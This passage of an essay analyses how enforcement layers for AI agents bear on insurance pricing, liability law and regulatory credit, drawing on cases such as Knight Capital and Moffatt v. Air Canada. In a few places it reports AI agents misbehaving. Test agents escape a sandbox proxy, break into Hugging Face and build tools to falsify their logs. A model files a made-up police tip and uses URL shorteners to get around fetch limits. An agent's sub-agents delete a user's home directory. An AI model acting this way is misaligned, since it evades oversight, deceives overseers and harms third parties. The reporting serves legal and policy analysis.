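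Both results can be true because Microsoft counted accounts, while an insurer pays for what happens to a whole company. An attacker who can't get past the login may exploit unpatched software instead. An enforcement layer could likewise have a very low miss rate on the actions it checks but only a modest effect on the company's losses. Marsh McLennan's figure also has weaknesses, because it relies on companies' descriptions of their own security, some of which are wrong.

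International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, stated on its application to the insurer Travelers that it used MFA for administrators' access. Ransomware hit the company in May 2022, soon after the policy began. Travelers said its investigation found that MFA protected only the firewall, not the servers. In July, Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy, that is, to treat it as if it had never existed. The two sides agreed to the rescission in August, so no judge decided whether the answer was false or how much it mattered.

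The retailer could easily make the same mistake. Its manager, unaware of the Christmas key, might tell the insurer that the layer checks all refunds. Illinois law lets an insurer rescind a policy over a false statement that materially affects the risk, even if the applicant didn't mean to deceive. If the policy were rescinded, the retailer would also lose its cover for an unrelated data theft. English law is more lenient on careless mistakes. If the insurer would have charged more had it known the truth, it may reduce the payout proportionally, so a retailer that wrongly received a 10 per cent discount would still recover 90 per cent of its loss.

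Insurers should ask applicants which keys can pay refunds, which of those keys go through the enforcement layer, and what they found when they compared last month's bank records with the log. These questions would be more useful than "Do you use an enforcement layer?", since almost anyone who has bought one would answer yes to that. Answering the more specific questions would probably lead the retailer to discover the Christmas key.

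### Can insurers price what regulators cannot assess?

A LawAI article, whose author works for AIUC, gives reasons why insurers might assess enforcement layers well. Insurers want to offer lower premiums to attract customers, and once they sell a policy, every loss they help prevent saves them money. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and monitor how people drive. Insurers can also learn from outcomes without understanding the software. If companies with a certain layer claim less often, insurers can charge them less, whatever the reason.

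This works only if there are enough claims to compare. Suppose 2 per cent of companies without a layer make an agent-related claim each year, and 1 per cent of companies with one do. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, an insurer needs about 2,300 company-years of records from each group. If a layer reduces claims only by a factor of 1.4, as MFA did, the insurer needs about 8,000. With 500 customers in each group, collecting those records would take almost five years in the first case and 16 in the second, and the models and layers in use would have changed by then.

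None of the AI insurance products that Leung and colleagues studied has a published claims history. A companion paper compared the cover on offer with 3,054 public AI incidents and found little relation between them. Seven products covered gradual decline in a model's performance, for which it found no recorded incidents. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Public incidents aren't insurance claims, and gradual decline rarely makes the news, but the mismatch gives little reason to think insurers know which risks cause losses.

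Insurers can reply that they have priced new risks before without long records. Zhu points out that cyber insurers began by using scenarios, estimating their exposure and limiting their total commitments. Insurers could also use evidence other than claims. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes underwriting from traces, the records of what agents did. The retailer's agent leads to perhaps five insurance claims in its lifetime but makes 10,000 refund proposals a month, so traces would provide evidence much faster.

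Enforcement layers could help supply those traces. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, from the Casualty Actuarial Society, attributes the difficulty of pricing agents to thin audit trails and unpredictable behaviour. A layer with fixed rules and a protected log reduces both problems. But the agent must not be able to alter the log. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking test escaped through a flaw in a proxy meant to confine them and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They then spent days developing tools to falsify their own activity logs, as Rosanes recounts. OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test, so a refund agent is unlikely to try this. An insurer that relies on logs should still require a copy outside the agent's environment.

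A regulator could not determine from even an accurate premium whether enforcement layers prevent harm. If careful companies tend to buy layers and would have had fewer losses anyway, an insurer can reasonably offer them a discount even if the layer does nothing. A regulator that took the discount as proof that layers prevent harm, and then required one everywhere, would make companies pay for layers that don't help. Premiums also reflect only the losses that insurers pay, so they would exclude most of the harm to a job applicant who never learns that an agent rejected her unfairly.

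Insurers are free to experiment with discounts, but that doesn't give them better evidence, and the history of cyber insurance also gives reason for doubt. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose 2025 study Allen discusses, conclude that cyber-insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* adds that insurers could not entirely replace regulators, and that expensive cover could drive small European companies away from AI.

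### Customers that share a model or a layer

Insurance works best when losses are independent. If an insurer covers 1,000 retailers, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing 100,000 euros in a year, it expects ten claims, or 1 million euros. If the losses are independent, a year with 20 or more claims comes about once in 300 years. But if all the retailers use the same model and only a faulty update can cause a loss, the insurer faces a single loss of 100 million euros about once a century. The average cost is still 1 million euros a year, but an insurer whose premiums covered only that average would go bankrupt when the loss came.

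The AIUC report presents a scenario, not a forecast, in which a severe AI event causes direct losses of around 100 billion dollars. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers losses accumulating across many policyholders when a single model fails. They consider this the only really new insurability problem among those they studied.

Enforcement layers could reduce this correlation. If a model update makes every agent propose wrongful refunds, each retailer's rules will stop a different share of them. A daily cap on each payment key would also limit the loss at every company, whatever caused it.

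If many customers use the same enforcement layer, an update that caused it to load no rules could let all their agents act unchecked at the same time. A layer designed to block everything when it fails would prevent those unchecked actions, but thousands of companies might then claim for interrupted business at once. An insurer should therefore record which model and which layer each customer uses, and limit its total exposure to each.

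### When the insurer sells the layer

Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that announced 10 million dollars in seed funding in October 2026, combines an enforcement layer with insurance. According to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026), Harbor inventories a company's agents and measures the risk of each. It checks every decision the agents make against the company's rules and blocks violations before they take effect. It then insures the remaining risk, and reassesses each agent's risk whenever its model, tools or data change.

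Harbor argues that an insurer that pays for losses has a strong incentive to measure accurately and make the controls work. AIUC's supporters make a similar argument for its certificates. Harbor also observes its customers' agents all year, rather than reviewing an annual form as most insurers do.

An old precedent is Hartford Steam Boiler, now part of Munich Re, which has inspected the boilers it insures since the nineteenth century but did not build them or their safety valves. Harbor, by contrast, supplies the enforcement layer, inspects it and decides what credit it deserves, and it has little reason to tell a customer that a competitor's layer works better.

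Harbor's incentives could also change after a loss. Suppose the retailer claims for 500 wrongful refunds, and the policy excludes refunds that bypassed the layer. Whether Harbor has to pay would then depend on its own log. An independent copy of the log and an outside adjuster for disputed claims would make this fairer.

The harder problem is that a fault in Harbor's software could cause losses at many customers and empty the fund that is supposed to pay them. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) says Harbor wants to cover the remaining risk with its own money. If that meant only its seed funding, a single bad update that cost 100 customers $100,000 each would use up all of it. Backing from a large insurer or reinsurer would solve much of this, and would also give someone outside Harbor a reason to test the layer. Customers should ask who backs the policies before they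 rely on the cover.

### Allen's four proposals

Allen thinks governments should help the market instead of waiting for it. He proposes four measures for the United States.

A national database of AI incidents comes first, because the other measures depend on its data. Companies would report routine incidents to NIST voluntarily and anonymously, as pilots report near misses, in return for some legal protection. They would have to report severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. Schwarcz and Wolff, despite their doubts about insurers as regulators, also want mandatory collection of standardised data. To help assess enforcement layers, each report should state whether a layer checked the action and what the result was. The database would also need to include how many companies use layers, because a 60 per cent share of incidents involving a layer would look bad for layers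 if 30 per cent of companies used them, but rather good if 90 per cent did.

Allen also wants a group of state and federal officials to review the exclusions before insurers adopt a second set for agents. The group would recommend how broad exclusions should be, map what companies can no longer insure, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London required such declarations from its insurers for cyber risks from 2019. The group could consider an exception for agents with a tested enforcement layer, since a flat exclusion gives companies no reason to install one.

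The third measure is a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, modelled on American nuclear insurance. Private insurers would pay first, then an industry-financed fund, then the government. The AIUC report suggests about $500 million for the private share and a fund in the low tens of billions. This would address the shared-model problem better than any discount could, but Congress would have to define in advance which failures qualify. Allen would wait for loss data before setting up the backstop.

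Finally, governments would license independent organisations to verify AI systems and speed up work on standards for them to use. Connecticut has authorised a pilot with up to five such organisations from July 2027. An insurer could rely on their findings instead of a form the customer fills in. With such findings, Travelers might have discovered the gap it alleged before it sold the policy. The idea comes from the non-profit Fathom, which also funded Allen's paper, so his endorsement carries less weight than an outsider's would.

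The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey consider the worries about insurability exaggerated. They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to develop as it did for cyber risks. Allen replies that better information would bring that market years sooner, and that a government backstop would cost nothing if it were never used. His case for the database is persuasive, since it is cheap and useful either way. His case for the backstop is weaker, because companies and insurers may take more risk once they expect the government to pay for the worst losses, even if it never has to.

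## Who is liable when an allowed action causes harm

If no insurer pays for a loss, liability law decides who bears it. Up to four companies may have contributed to the loss: the deployer, the agent's provider, the developer of its language model, and the vendor of the enforcement layer. An allowed action is awkward for all of them because the enforcement layer checked it and let it through.

Liability depends a lot on whether the victim lost only money or was physically injured, because the law treats these very differently. Suppose enforcement layers allow two harmful actions. In the first, the retailer's agent sends a customer's 480-euro refund for a coffee machine to a fraudster's card. In the second, an agent in a factory swings a robot arm while a delivery driver is walking past, and the arm breaks his shoulder.

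### Debts and promises

The customer has the easier claim because the retailer owes her a refund, and paying a stranger doesn't settle that debt. She doesn't need to prove that anyone was careless, so the quality of the layer is irrelevant to her claim. She would have trouble suing the other three companies because she has no contract with them, and without one, courts in the United States, England and Germany rarely award damages for carelessness that caused only financial loss.

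Companies are also responsible for what their software tells customers. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that travellers could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after the trip. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but the same reasoning would apply to an agent.

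An enforcement layer that checks tool calls would not have helped Air Canada, because a wrong answer in a chat is not a tool call. A layer can even cause such a dispute if the retailer's agent promises a refund of 480 euros and the layer then blocks the payment. The customer may be able to hold the retailer to the promise, and the log entry for the blocked refund will help her prove that the agent made it. The retailer should therefore tell the agent about the limits as well as enforce them.

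A California law, AB 316, has barred the airline's argument more generally since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It may still dispute what caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or blame someone else. An enforcement layer is therefore still useful as evidence. A factory in California could not argue that the agent moved the arm by itself, but it could show that it had a rule against moving the arm near people and that a faulty sensor kept the rule from working.

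### Is it careless to do without a layer?

The driver has no contract that covers the robot. To get damages from the factory, he must usually prove negligence, meaning that the factory failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused his injury. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive to make such claims easier when AI is involved, but withdrew it in 2025, so each country's own law still applies.

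A factory without an enforcement layer might argue that most of its competitors don't have one either. The classic American case on this argument is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed forecasts that had sent other tugs to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand found the owner liable anyway, writing that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

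The driver could use this case against the factory, but he would also have to show that a layer would probably have stopped the movement. That was easy to show with the radios, because other captains had heard the forecast and taken shelter. It would also be easy with a fixed rule against moving the arm when a person is within two metres, but much harder with a layer that looks for suspicious patterns. Yang's pattern rules missed more than half of the harmful actions in unfamiliar cases, so on that evidence such a layer would more likely than not have allowed the movement.

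Hand later expressed the idea of reasonable care as a formula, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose the two-metre rule costs the factory 4,000 euros a year in lost production and cuts the yearly chance of a serious injury from 1 in 200 to 1 in 5,000. If such an injury costs 1.5 million euros, the rule saves an expected 7,200 euros a year, and a careful factory would adopt it. A further rule that stopped the robot whenever a visitor was in the building might cost 200,000 euros and could save at most another 300. Courts seldom have figures this clean, and many judges never calculate at all, but the example shows why the question is usually about a particular rule and not about whether the company "had a layer".

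It also shows how having a layer can raise the standard that its owner must meet. A factory without a layer would have to buy and install one before it could enforce the two-metre rule. A factory that already has one needs only an afternoon of an engineer's time to add the rule, so failing to add it is harder to excuse.

### Why following the rules is not immunity

Complying with regulations helps a defendant, but usually only as evidence. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, treats compliance with a safety statute as a sign of care that does not rule out negligence. Legislators write general minimum rules, often years in advance, and a company may know about a danger they never considered. For example, a bank can fully comply with the EU's access rules and still forget to limit reimbursements per customer.

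Medical devices are the best-known exception. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over devices that had gone through the FDA's premarket approval. Congress had written a clause to that effect, and the court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court let a musician who had lost part of her arm to gangrene keep her damages from a drug maker, although the FDA had approved the drug's label. No comparable clause protected drug makers. Enforcement layers also lack such a clause, and they don't undergo a review as extensive as the FDA's review of devices.

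### The revised Product Liability Directive

In the EU, the driver can also seek compensation without proving that anyone was careless. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and products now include AI and other software. The software is covered whether it runs on the factory's own computers or in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial agent is liable if a defect in that agent causes harm.

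The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction moved the date from 9 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products stay under the 1985 directive. The relevant date may be hard to establish for a cloud service that changes every week.

Member states had until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and many were late. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. The German parliament passed its law in the second week of October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Five days before the deadline, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the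 Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament. The delay matters to victims because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties, so an injured person cannot sue a manufacturer on the directive alone. Until there is a national law, the injured person can ask a court to interpret the old law in light of the directive, or seek damages from the state for being late.

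A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable use, the other products likely to operate alongside it, and its ability to keep learning. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose, a factor that closely fits enforcement layers. A vendor that advertises its layer as keeping robots away from people will find it hard to argue later that nobody should have expected it to do so.

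The maker of a component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. If the provider builds the layer into its agent, the driver can sue both the provider and the layer's maker, and either may have to compensate him in full. If the factory buys the layer separately, the layer is a product in its own right and the vendor is its manufacturer. The language model is probably a component of the agent, but a model that sometimes proposes dangerous movements may not be defective if its developer tells customers to add external limits.

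The driver must still prove a defect, his damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once he has made his claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes a defect. It also presumes one if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. This last presumption will help less at first, because the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, he only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have drafted the "excessively difficult" condition in less demanding language, which may conflict with the directive.

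A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect came from its own update, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety while it still controlled the software. A manufacturer can also argue that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, a defence that Germany keeps and Finland excludes. Complying with a voluntary standard is not a defence, although the standard may help show what level of safety people could expect. If a hacker exploited a defect, the hacker's share of the blame does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the driver.

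### Why wrongful refunds fall outside the directive

The retailer cannot use any of this to recover its refunds, because only natural persons can claim and money paid to the wrong person is a purely financial loss, which is not covered. Claims must be for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. Property used exclusively for work and data used professionally don't count.

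The customer is a natural person, but her missing 480 euros are also a purely financial loss, so she has to rely on her contract. If the retailer also stored her family photographs for a printing service and the retailer's agent deleted them, she might have a claim against the agent's manufacturer for the lost data. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) lists data loss among the new grounds on which German consumers can claim. The directive also abolishes the old 500-euro threshold for property damage, as Januschewsky points out, so small claims become possible.

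The driver's broken shoulder and the wages he loses because of it are plainly covered, but he will have difficulty deciding whom to sue.

### Three versions of the accident

The table gives his prospects in an EU country that has adopted the new rules. His claim against the factory would be for negligence, and his claims against the other companies would mainly be for product liability.

| What went wrong | Factory (deployer) | Agent's provider | Model's developer | Layer's vendor |
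|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision: the layer used an old record of where people were | Possible, if it should have noticed the delay | Good, if the layer came built in | Weak | Good |
| Wrong rule: the factory left the loading bay off its list of protected areas | Good | Possible, if the instructions were misleading | Weak | Weak |
| Residual harm: the driver ducked under a barrier where no reasonable sensor would have found him | Weak | Possible, if people could expect a safer agent | Weak | Weak |

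The vendor is the first party responsible for a wrong decision, because the layer permitted a prohibited movement that it was meant to prevent. The vendor may reply that the factory's cameras sent their data late. If the provider sold the agent and the layer as one product, the driver doesn't have to resolve that dispute, because he can collect the full amount from either company and they can settle their shares afterwards. In the case of the diverted refund, by contrast, the retailer pays the customer at once and then has to prove the vendor's mistake itself, under a contract that the vendor probably wrote.

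When the rule was wrong, a claim is likely to focus on whoever wrote it. The factory knew that drivers crossed the loading bay and could have added it to the list of areas at almost no cost. The vendor can show that its software applied the rule as written. But if the vendor's consultants drew up the list, or the provider's manual told customers that the default areas were sufficient, the driver can also pursue the vendor or the provider. The factory could even count as a manufacturer if its changes to the system were a substantial modification. The retailer's rule was similarly flawed, because it let one customer collect thirty refunds of 190 euros. The retailer can sue that customer for fraud, but it has no claim against a vendor that never undertook to decide how many refunds a person should get.

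Residual harm usually creates no liability in negligence if the rules were reasonable, as the factory's were. Product liability depends instead on whether the agent was as safe as people may expect, and an agent can fall short of that even though everyone who built and ran it was careful. A court could find, for instance, that the agent should have moved the arm slowly whenever its view was blocked. The driver's own conduct may reduce his damages, possibly to nothing. If a customer lies about a broken lamp, the retailer has lost only 45 euros and can ask for the money back.

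The model's developer faces little liability in all three rows. The driver would need to show that the model itself was defective, and the developer will point out that the provider chose the model, connected it to a robot and decided what limits to set. The developer would face more liability if it had marketed the model for controlling machinery near people. In the United States, the driver's position is less certain in all three rows because courts disagree about whether software is a product.

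### How contracts move the loss

Reed Smith warns that companies cannot use contracts to exclude or limit their liability for software defects. The ban protects victims, but businesses can still agree among themselves who ultimately bears the cost, and vendors' standard terms usually leave most of it with the customer.

Suppose the retailer pays 12,000 euros a year for its layer, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, as is common for business software. A faulty update then lets through 10,000 wrongful refunds of 190 euros each. The retailer loses 1.9 million euros and recovers at most 12,000, or 0.6 per cent. With a free open-source layer it would probably recover nothing, because the usual licences disclaim all warranties. Some countries restrict such terms. German courts, for example, review standard terms even between businesses and will not enforce a clause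 that excludes liability for deliberate harm.

The vendor has a fair argument for some cap on its liability. It doesn't know what the retailer's agent can spend, and it could not cover losses of 1.9 million euros for a fee of 12,000 a year. Under a sensible compromise, the retailer would accept the low cap for mistakes in its own rules, and the vendor would accept a much higher one where a replay of the logged facts shows that the software misapplied a rule. I doubt many vendors would offer this unprompted.

 

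Contracts also matter in the driver's accident, but only after he has been compensated. Suppose the provider pays him 200,000 euros and then asks the vendor, a start-up, for half. Under the directive, a company that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree in advance to waive its right to recover money from that firm. Small vendors will want that clause, and a provider that signs it takes on the risk of the layer's mistakes. Reed Smith advises companies to specify in their contracts who is responsible for safety updates and who must supply the information needed to defend a claim. For an enforcement layer, most of that information is in the log.

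### A false tip to the police

An AI agent can cause harm through a channel that nobody has blocked. On 18 July 2026, for example, the AI developer Anthropic was running a test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and performed tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a police tip form, and the model submitted a made-up tip about seeing someone near the scene. Anthropic describes this and other cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) and rates their real-world impact as minimal.

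Anthropic had instructed the model not to buy anything, sign in, open accounts, give out personal data or make destructive submissions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its instructions "did not rule out form submissions". No enforcement layer failed, because these were only instructions to the model. But a layer that applied the same list would probably have allowed the tip, so the case is a good example of a wrong rule.

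Allowing the false murder tip could also be called a wrong decision, since such a tip is arguably destructive. If separate companies were involved, a lot of money could depend on whether "destructive" covers false tips, because the vendor's layer misapplied the rule if it does and the deployer wrote a bad rule if it doesn't. Rules that name the forbidden action, such as "submit no form on a police website", leave less to argue about. In this case Anthropic had developed the model and designed and run the test, so there was no other company to blame.

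Nobody seems to have a claim for damages, because negligence without damage gives no right to compensation. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website's system marked the tip as spam and police never received it. If detectives had read the tip and arrested an innocent man, he could argue that inventing evidence is a foreseeable result of letting a model fill in random forms. Anthropic would answer that the police chose to arrest him on one vague tip. The city would have trouble recovering its detectives' wages, because American courts generally treat ordinary police work as a public expense. Under the EU's directive, the arrest itself would not count as damage, though a medically recognised psychological injury might.

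Anthropic later switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The US federal rules of evidence would bar a plaintiff from using this later precaution to prove that the company had been negligent. The retailer could likewise add a missing refund limit after a loss without the change being used to prove its negligence.

The report may matter more in cases involving other companies. It also describes Claude using URL shorteners to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. A deployer whose agent does something similar next year will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

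### What the logs prove

Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Without those logs, probably nobody would have known where the tip came from. The logs also show that the evidence sat on the company's computers for 72 days before anyone noticed, a delay the police called unacceptable. Logs often help a company trace an incident while also providing evidence against the company.

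Air Canada gave the tribunal little information about how its chatbot worked, which probably did not help its case. A factory with a complete log can explain what happened and may be able to show that a supplier was at fault.

Records of blocked actions create more legal risk for their owner. Suppose the factory's log shows that the layer blocked 212 attempts to move the arm near people in the month before the accident. The factory will argue that the layer worked 212 times out of 213. The driver's lawyer will argue that the factory had 212 warnings about its agent and kept using it. Both arguments are reasonable, and the outcome may depend on whether anybody looked at the warnings. A note showing that an engineer changed the agent's instructions in the second week would help the factory more than the miss rate would.

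Deleting such records is a poor solution. An American judge may tell the jury to assume that deliberately destroyed data were unfavourable, and under the EU directive a product is presumed defective if its manufacturer fails to disclose evidence. Routine deletion is also risky, because an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A factory that deletes its logs after six months, the AI Act's minimum, may have no evidence left to defend itself. It should keep the records of any accident or near miss for much longer, and remove personal data it doesn't need.

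The directive's disclosure rules apply to defendants in product cases, so the driver may need to use national procedure to obtain a log that only the factory holds. If a manufacturer has to disclose evidence, raw log entries may not be enough, because Reed Smith points out that courts can order companies to present evidence in an understandable form. The firm also notes that communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged in many member states, so the court could see an internal legal memo warning about the loading bay.

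### A safe harbour for certified layers?

A safe harbour is a law that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Vendors and deployers might want one that prevents a company with a certified enforcement layer from being sued for negligence over an action the layer allowed.

The best argument for certification is legal uncertainty. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that there are few precedents on who pays for damage by AI agents or how careful companies must be. A small retailer cannot tell which of a hundred possible rules a court will later consider essential, and after an accident the missing rule always looks obvious. A certificate would give the retailer a definite standard to meet and spare it the cost of a trial.

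There is a precedent in data security. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against certain claims over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. But that condition applies to a company's whole security programme, whereas a certified layer is one product within such a programme, and its certificate may be based on tests that used a demonstration rule set. Immunity on that basis would protect the factory that left the loading bay off its list, even though no assessor had seen that list.

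A safe harbour also helps careless companies most. Suppose 100 victims sue companies with certified layers, and courts would find 70 of the companies careful and 30 careless. The 70 would win anyway, so the safe harbour saves them only legal costs and worry. The other 30 would avoid paying for harm they could reasonably have prevented, leaving their victims to bear the loss. The savings for the 70 are real, but it is hard to justify making injured people pay for them.

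An EU member state could not apply such a rule to product claims, because the directive generally forbids stricter or more lenient national rules. It could apply the rule only to claims under its own negligence law.

In October 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argued that existing liability law would make AI safer than new regulation would. On 9 October the administration's AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Eastland also quotes legal experts who doubt that current law is strong enough, and Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, who considers it unsettled whether developers or users are responsible.

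Bessent and Sacks's argument is a reason to oppose a broad safe harbour. If liability is to take the place of regulation, exempting certified companies removes the main pressure on them, unless the certifier examines each deployment about as thoroughly as the FDA examines a device. The uncertainty that Hayum describes is a better reason for legislators to define each party's liability than to exempt certified companies in advance.

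## How credit changes behaviour, and what forms it could take

A safe harbour is only one way to reward companies for installing an enforcement layer. The general argument for rewarding them has four premises:

1. An enforcement layer reduces harm.
2. Someone outside the company can verify the reduction.
3. Deployers will spend too little on layers unless they get something in return.
4. Credit will not weaken other safeguards.

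Published tests support the claim that enforcement layers reduce harm, at least for violations that a fixed rule can define. An assessor can verify much of that reduction by examining the running deployment. The claims about spending and other safeguards are predictions of how companies will behave. Older rules for similar controls in stock trading, card payments and aircraft provide some evidence about these predictions.

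### Do companies need a reward?

In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software-engineering agents, participants reported that teams sometimes avoided safeguards that might reduce performance, even when they knew the risks. One said, "For efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". Another described an agent that started several thousand sub-agents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's home directory. The study recommends intercepting tool calls and setting other limits outside the prompt.

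Other developers add limits without any reward. Of the 35 participants in *The Perils of Agency* (2026), 7 had users confirm, approve or revise an agent's actions, and 15 made agents more predictable, for example by restricting them to predetermined actions. Neither study tested whether a discount or a lighter legal duty would have changed anyone's decision.

How much a company is willing to pay for a layer should depend on who bears the loss. The retailer bears most of the cost of wrongful refunds, because it still owes the money to a customer whose refund went to a fraudster. In the earlier example, a layer cut the retailer's yearly losses from 7,400 euros to 3,980, so the layer is worth up to 3,420 euros a year. If a vendor charges 12,000, the retailer should refuse. With a reward large enough to make it buy the layer, it would spend 12,000 euros to prevent 3,420 euros of harm, when a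 cap on its payment key would provide some of the same protection almost free.

The employer with the recruitment agent has a weaker incentive. If the agent leaks applicants' files or sends rejections nobody has reviewed, the applicants suffer most of the harm, and many will never find out, so the employer will tend to spend too little. But a layer can do little about unfair rankings, which are probably the largest risk. The incentive argument is strongest for harms that fall on outsiders and that a fixed rule can stop, such as leaks and unreviewed rejections.

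Even for those harms, underspending doesn't show that companies need a reward. A regulator could require the control instead, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did for stockbrokers in 2010.

### Stockbrokers and naked access

Many American brokers let large customers, such as hedge funds, send orders to an exchange under the broker's identity. With "naked access", nobody checked these orders before they reached the exchange. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) cites an estimate that naked access accounted for 38 per cent of daily US share trading. Some brokers refused to offer it because of the danger, but the SEC feared that competition would force them to. Checks slow orders down, so a broker that ran them could lose fast-trading customers to one that didn't.

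The possible losses were large. In the SEC's example, a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at 20 dollars. If nobody notices for two minutes, it places 720 million dollars' worth of orders.

The SEC's Rule 15c3-5 requires every broker with market access to automatically block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. Because all brokers must run the checks, a customer can't avoid them by switching brokers. The SEC accepted that the rule would slow trading and could make shares harder to buy and sell. It estimated that a broker with two connections to each of two trading venues could rent the technology for $96,000 a year, while one commenter expected costs of more than $1 million and another expected more than $2 million.

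The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with a narrow exception for customers that are also registered brokers. A broker may buy the software from a vendor that is independent of its customer, but the broker must check that the software works and remains fully responsible for it. The SEC objected that a customer in charge of the checks on its own orders "would be policing itself". The same principle applied to agents would let the retailer rent a layer from a specialist, but would not let it give the agent's supplier control of the refund limit.

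### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, was already subject to the rule when it lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to Knight's router, the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market.

Knight stopped using one of the router's functions in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the code that counted shares already traded and did not retest the old function. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had turned on the old function, so orders that reached the eighth server turned the old function on again.

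After the market opened, that server processed 212 customer orders. It had no working count of the shares already traded, so it kept sending more orders to fill those 212. In 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades involving 397 million shares. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven correct servers, which then failed in the same way. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

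Knight had plenty of controls, including several that checked orders before they reached the router, but none compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it automatically. The main risk monitor could not stop an order, and it relied on people watching a screen that did not show the limits. Knight's compliance staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended.

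Knight might well have earned credit under a scheme that rewarded companies for having controls. A similar failure would occur at the retailer if the layer correctly approved one refund of 45 euros and the payment software then paid it a thousand times. A check that only examines the agent's request would miss this, so the retailer would need to compare approvals with payments while the system is running.

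Knight agreed to pay a 12-million-dollar penalty and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. It was the first case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). The penalty was less than 3 per cent of the loss, which had pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported. Knight lacked adequate controls even though it had its own money at stake and a legal duty to have them. A reward would probably have made little difference, because its staff believed they already complied.

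Requiring a control also doesn't guarantee that companies run it well. More than a decade later, FINRA's *Market Access Rule* still lists brokers that set unreasonable limits, exclude some order types from the checks, or rely on vendors' tools they don't understand. The list doesn't show how common these failures are, so it is weak evidence about the rule's overall effect. But it suggests a regulator needs to keep inspecting after every company has installed the control.

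### A firewall instead of a code review

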